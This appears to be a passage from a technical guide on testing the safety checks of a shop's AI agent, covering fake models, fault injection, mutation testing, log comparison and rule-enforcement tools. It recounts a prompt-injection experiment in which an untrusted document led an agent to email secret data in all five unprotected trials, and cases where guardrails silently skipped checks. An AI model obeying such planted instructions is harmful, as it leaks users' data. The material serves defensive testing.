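A real model may word its answer differently each time, and may refuse to write the harmful answer that a test needs. Testers therefore replace the main model with a fake one that returns prepared answers and tool calls. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines fake models with traces and automatic comparisons of expected and actual results, but offers only qualitative evidence that this helps.

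Building good fakes takes some work. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests of ten large open-source agents, all of which used fakes extensively. The best-tested agent, Kimi Code, had reusable helpers that produced model responses with all the required fields, and small local servers that imitated a provider. OpenClaw's developers also wrote many fakes but organised them less well, which made it harder to set up tests of code deep inside the program.

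Suppose that the shop now has a triage agent and a refund agent. It can stream an answer or send it whole, the text can pass through the first agent or a later one, and the text to check can be a customer's message, a tool result or a final answer. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 paths:

| Text to check | First agent, not streamed | First agent, streamed | Later agent, not streamed | Later agent, streamed |
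|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tool result | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Final answer | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

For paths 1 to 4, the tester types a sample card number and checks what the fake model received. For paths 5 to 8, the order-lookup tool returns the card number instead. For paths 9 to 12, the fake model writes an answer containing another customer's address, and the tester checks what reached the customer's side.

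A test should confirm that the check ran before the text was sent, not just that it ran. According to NeuralTrust, LiteLLM's gateway checks a streamed answer only after sending the text. A test of path 10 that searched the log for a verdict would therefore pass even though the customer had received the address.

The tester should also look for the shop's own refusal message, since a request can fail for other reasons. One part of Netresearch's software treated a safety check's verdict as an unexpected error and returned status 500. A test that counted any failed request as a block could not have distinguished that verdict from a crash.

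Twelve tests don't cover the arguments of the email tool or the help pages from the retriever, which each need their own test. Testing both the first message of a conversation and a later one doubles the number of paths to 24, and adding a fallback model doubles it again to 48. If that is too many, the shop should start with the paths that can send an email or pay a refund.

### Disabling checks on purpose

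Engineers call it fault injection when they cause a failure deliberately to see how a system responds. The shop should do this on a test copy of the assistant whose email tool can't reach real customers. If it has chosen to fail closed and uses the stricter guard-model code from the section on failures, it should see these results:

| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The guard model's server is unreachable | The customer gets a refusal |
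| The guard model's key has expired | The customer gets a refusal, and staff get an alert |
| The guard model takes a minute to reply | The customer gets a refusal after the time limit |
| The guard model replies "I can't help with that." | The customer gets a refusal, and the log records an unreadable verdict |
| Redaction stops with an error | The run ends before the model call |
| Nobody responds to an approval request | The email stays unsent |

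A tester can also delete a check, such as the guard model, and rerun the other tests. If they all still pass, none of them was testing that check. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, recommend a test of this kind for every route to a powerful action.

A mutation testing program automatically makes many small changes to code, such as reversing a condition, and counts how many cause a test to fail. Xiong and colleagues applied this method to code that depends on a model's output in the ten agents they studied. On average, the existing tests detected only 33.6 percent of the changes, ranging from 3.6 percent for RD-Agent to 70.9 percent for Kimi Code. About 38 percent of the changes were in code that no test ran, and another 26 percent were in code that tests ran without detecting them.

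Common tools for testing language-model applications may not offer mutation testing. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a tool that does, reports that deepeval and promptfoo lack it.

### Counting how often each check runs

Tests before a release can't cover a path that nobody thought of. While the assistant is running, the shop can compare the answers it sends with the guard model's records:

```
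every 10 minutes:
    sent    = IDs of answers the web server sent 10 to 20 minutes ago
    checked = IDs of answers with a completed guard_model record
    missing = sent - checked
    if missing is not empty:
        alert("Answers without a check", missing)
```

The program waits ten minutes so that slow records can arrive. It then compares IDs instead of totals, because the totals can match even when some answers were never checked. If the assistant sent 1,000 answers and the guard model ran 1,000 times, the guard model may have checked 30 answers twice after retries and missed 30 others.

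Each check needs its own comparison. The earlier request about order 4417 should produce one guard-model record, three redaction records (one for each model call) and one approval. The number of emails should come from the email service's log, since the agent's records may be incomplete.

Some gateways already report which checks they applied. LiteLLM lists them in a response header, `x-litellm-applied-guardrails`, which a test can read. With NeuralTrust's check, every request that reaches the model should produce one log line for the input and one for the output. These lines appear only if the gateway's log level is set to INFO. If only input lines appear, the administrator has left `post_call` out of the settings.

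Missing records can cause false alerts. When Datadog's library lost the traces of blocked requests, a comparison like this would have flagged those requests as unchecked even though the check had worked. Those alerts would still have been worth investigating. The records should contain little more than an ID, a time and a status, because fuller records can expose credentials, as LiteLLM's did.

### Which tests would have found the LiteLLM bug

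Until March 2026, LiteLLM's gateway did not run checks tied to a model on answers that it sent whole. The methods above would have given different results:

| Test | Finds the bug? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up test | No | The configuration was correct |
| Calling the check directly with a bad answer | No | The check itself worked |
| Paths 1 to 8 | No | They test what the model receives |
| Paths 10 and 12 | No | The check ran on streamed answers |
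| Paths 9 and 11, with the check named in the request | No | The gateway ran checks that a request named |
| Paths 9 and 11, with the check tied only to the model | Yes | The bad answer arrives |
| Disconnecting the guard model, then requesting an unstreamed answer | Yes | The answer arrives when a refusal should |
| Comparing answers with check records | Yes | Unstreamed answers have no record, but customers have already received them |

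The mistake in the fifth row is easy to make. A tester who wants to be sure the check runs may name it in the test request, and so test a path the shop's application never uses.

Netresearch had the reverse problem because its check ran only on unstreamed answers. Testing paths 10 and 12 would have revealed this, but testing paths 9 and 11 would not. LiteLLM's Bedrock connector had a bug that applied the input rules to answers. Counting how often the check ran would not have revealed the bug, because the check ran every time. A tester would have needed a prepared answer to find it.

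### What a passed test proves

One test per path is usually enough to find a missing check, because the check is absent for every request on that path. Estimating how often a guard model misses a harmful answer takes many more tests.

Suppose that a tester sends 300 different harmful answers and the guard model catches them all. The true miss rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance falls to 5 percent:

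(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the guard model misses at most about 1 percent of such answers. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A safety check that misses up to 1% of harmful answers may not be good enough. If the main model produced 5,000 harmful answers a day, up to about 50 of them could still reach customers.

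The trials also have to be independent, so 300 small variations on ten sentences provide much less evidence than 300 separate examples. Repeating one input 300 times shows only how consistent the guard model is on that input.

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 300 answers disclosed an address in English, the result is weak evidence of how well the guard model catches advice on fraud or addresses in Turkish. It is even weaker evidence of how well the model holds up against an attacker, who will keep looking for inputs it misses.

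The same calculation works for false alarms. If the guard model approves all 300 ordinary answers in a test, it may still reject up to 1 percent of ordinary answers in use. At a million ordinary answers a day, that would be up to 10,000 unnecessary refusals.

### How often developers test their checks

There seems to be no good survey of how many businesses install safety checks in their language-model applications, or how many test them. The best evidence comes from open-source projects.

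Dai and colleagues examined 157 agent projects on GitHub that had at least 100 stars in May 2026. Controls were common. Of the 148 projects in which a model could trigger commands on the computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation. Tests aimed at attacks were much rarer:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
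| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

The study also found that projects often protected one route to a powerful action while leaving a similar route less clearly protected. These figures show what was in the repositories, not whether it worked. The sample overrepresents coding and browser agents and excludes private tests, so a company's customer-support assistant may be tested better or worse than the figures suggest.

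Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 points where an agent's code makes a decision based on a model's output, and found that tests tried every outcome at only a quarter of them. The share was highest for decisions that enforce a policy, at 15 out of 30, perhaps because a test can simply replace the policy's answer with "allow" or "deny". It was only 9 out of 51 for error recovery, which probably includes much of the code that determines whether a check fails open.

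Automatic test generation may help. In the same paper, a tool called HarnessTester found 43 of 250 known bugs, while the best existing tool found 2. It also found 88 previously unreported bugs. Because it missed most of the known bugs, the shop would still need its own tests.

### Tools that work outside the agent's framework

A check attached to LangChain's hooks doesn't cover model calls made through another framework. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that 96 percent of the most-starred agent projects use more than one framework. Researchers have therefore built tools that enforce rules from outside the agent.

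*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which connects to several frameworks. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, and checks the action against written rules before it runs. One rule blocks an external email if both an untrusted document and secret data may have influenced it. FORGE can guarantee that the rules are enforced only if it intercepts every action (complete mediation) and its records are accurate.

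In one experiment, an untrusted document told an agent to email secret data to an outsider. The agent sent the data in all five trials when its only protection was a warning in its instructions, and in none of five with FORGE. Five trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 45 percent, so the main reason for confidence in FORGE is its rule, which blocks such emails however the model behaves.

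Other tools differ mainly in how much they rely on a language model. *AgentWall* (2026) uses fixed rules. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies rules or a small classifier first and sends only 3.1 percent of actions to a language model. *VIGIL* (2026) uses one language-model call to translate a written specification into a form that a logic program can check.

| Tool | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| AgentWall | 0.0002 seconds per decision |
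| FORGE | Under 0.001 seconds per decision (median) |
| Agent-Sentry | 0.07 seconds per run, or 2.4 seconds if a language model judged every action |
| VIGIL | 4.4 seconds per run, about 4 of them for the language-model call |

The tools' own developers made these measurements on different tasks, so small differences mean little. AgentWall's figure comes from a very small test set, in which AgentWall blocked one command it should have referred to a person.

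The time per decision also understates the total delay, because an agent may try something else after being blocked. FORGE increased the median running time of customer-service tasks by less than 7 percent, but it added 35 to 104 percent in the experiment with secret data.

*SARC* (2026) argues against using a second language model to approve actions, because it adds a slow call and is as unpredictable as the model it supervises. This is good advice for refunds and emails, where a rule can check the amount or the recipient. But a rule can't determine whether a paragraph is insulting, so the shop still needs a guard model for its answers.

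### Weighing the costs

Delay is the easiest drawback of safety checks to measure, and rules cause very little. False alarms may be a bigger drawback. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared several commercial products in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* and concluded that stronger security often makes an application less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products.

Palumbo and colleagues found the same trade-off in one benchmark but not in another. On AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised task completion from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. The rules in that test described the airline's own policies, so a blocked action was often a mistake that the agent could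 correct. The shop can expect a similar benefit from a rule that refuses to refund an order twice, but more customer complaints if it uses a broad filter for suspicious text.

Someone has to keep updating the fake model as the framework's message format changes, and review the pinned versions often enough to receive security fixes. A shop whose assistant only answers questions from public help pages could reasonably stop after the start-up test and a few known inputs. Once the assistant can send emails or pay refunds, the tests for those functions are worth the effort.

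The procedure also takes away some of the freedom that attracts developers to frameworks, such as being able to change the model by editing one line. The assistant won't start with a new model until someone updates the file of required versions, which they should do only after rerunning the tests. This is inconvenient when a provider fails outside working hours, so the shop can test a second model in advance and list it in the file as a permitted replacement.
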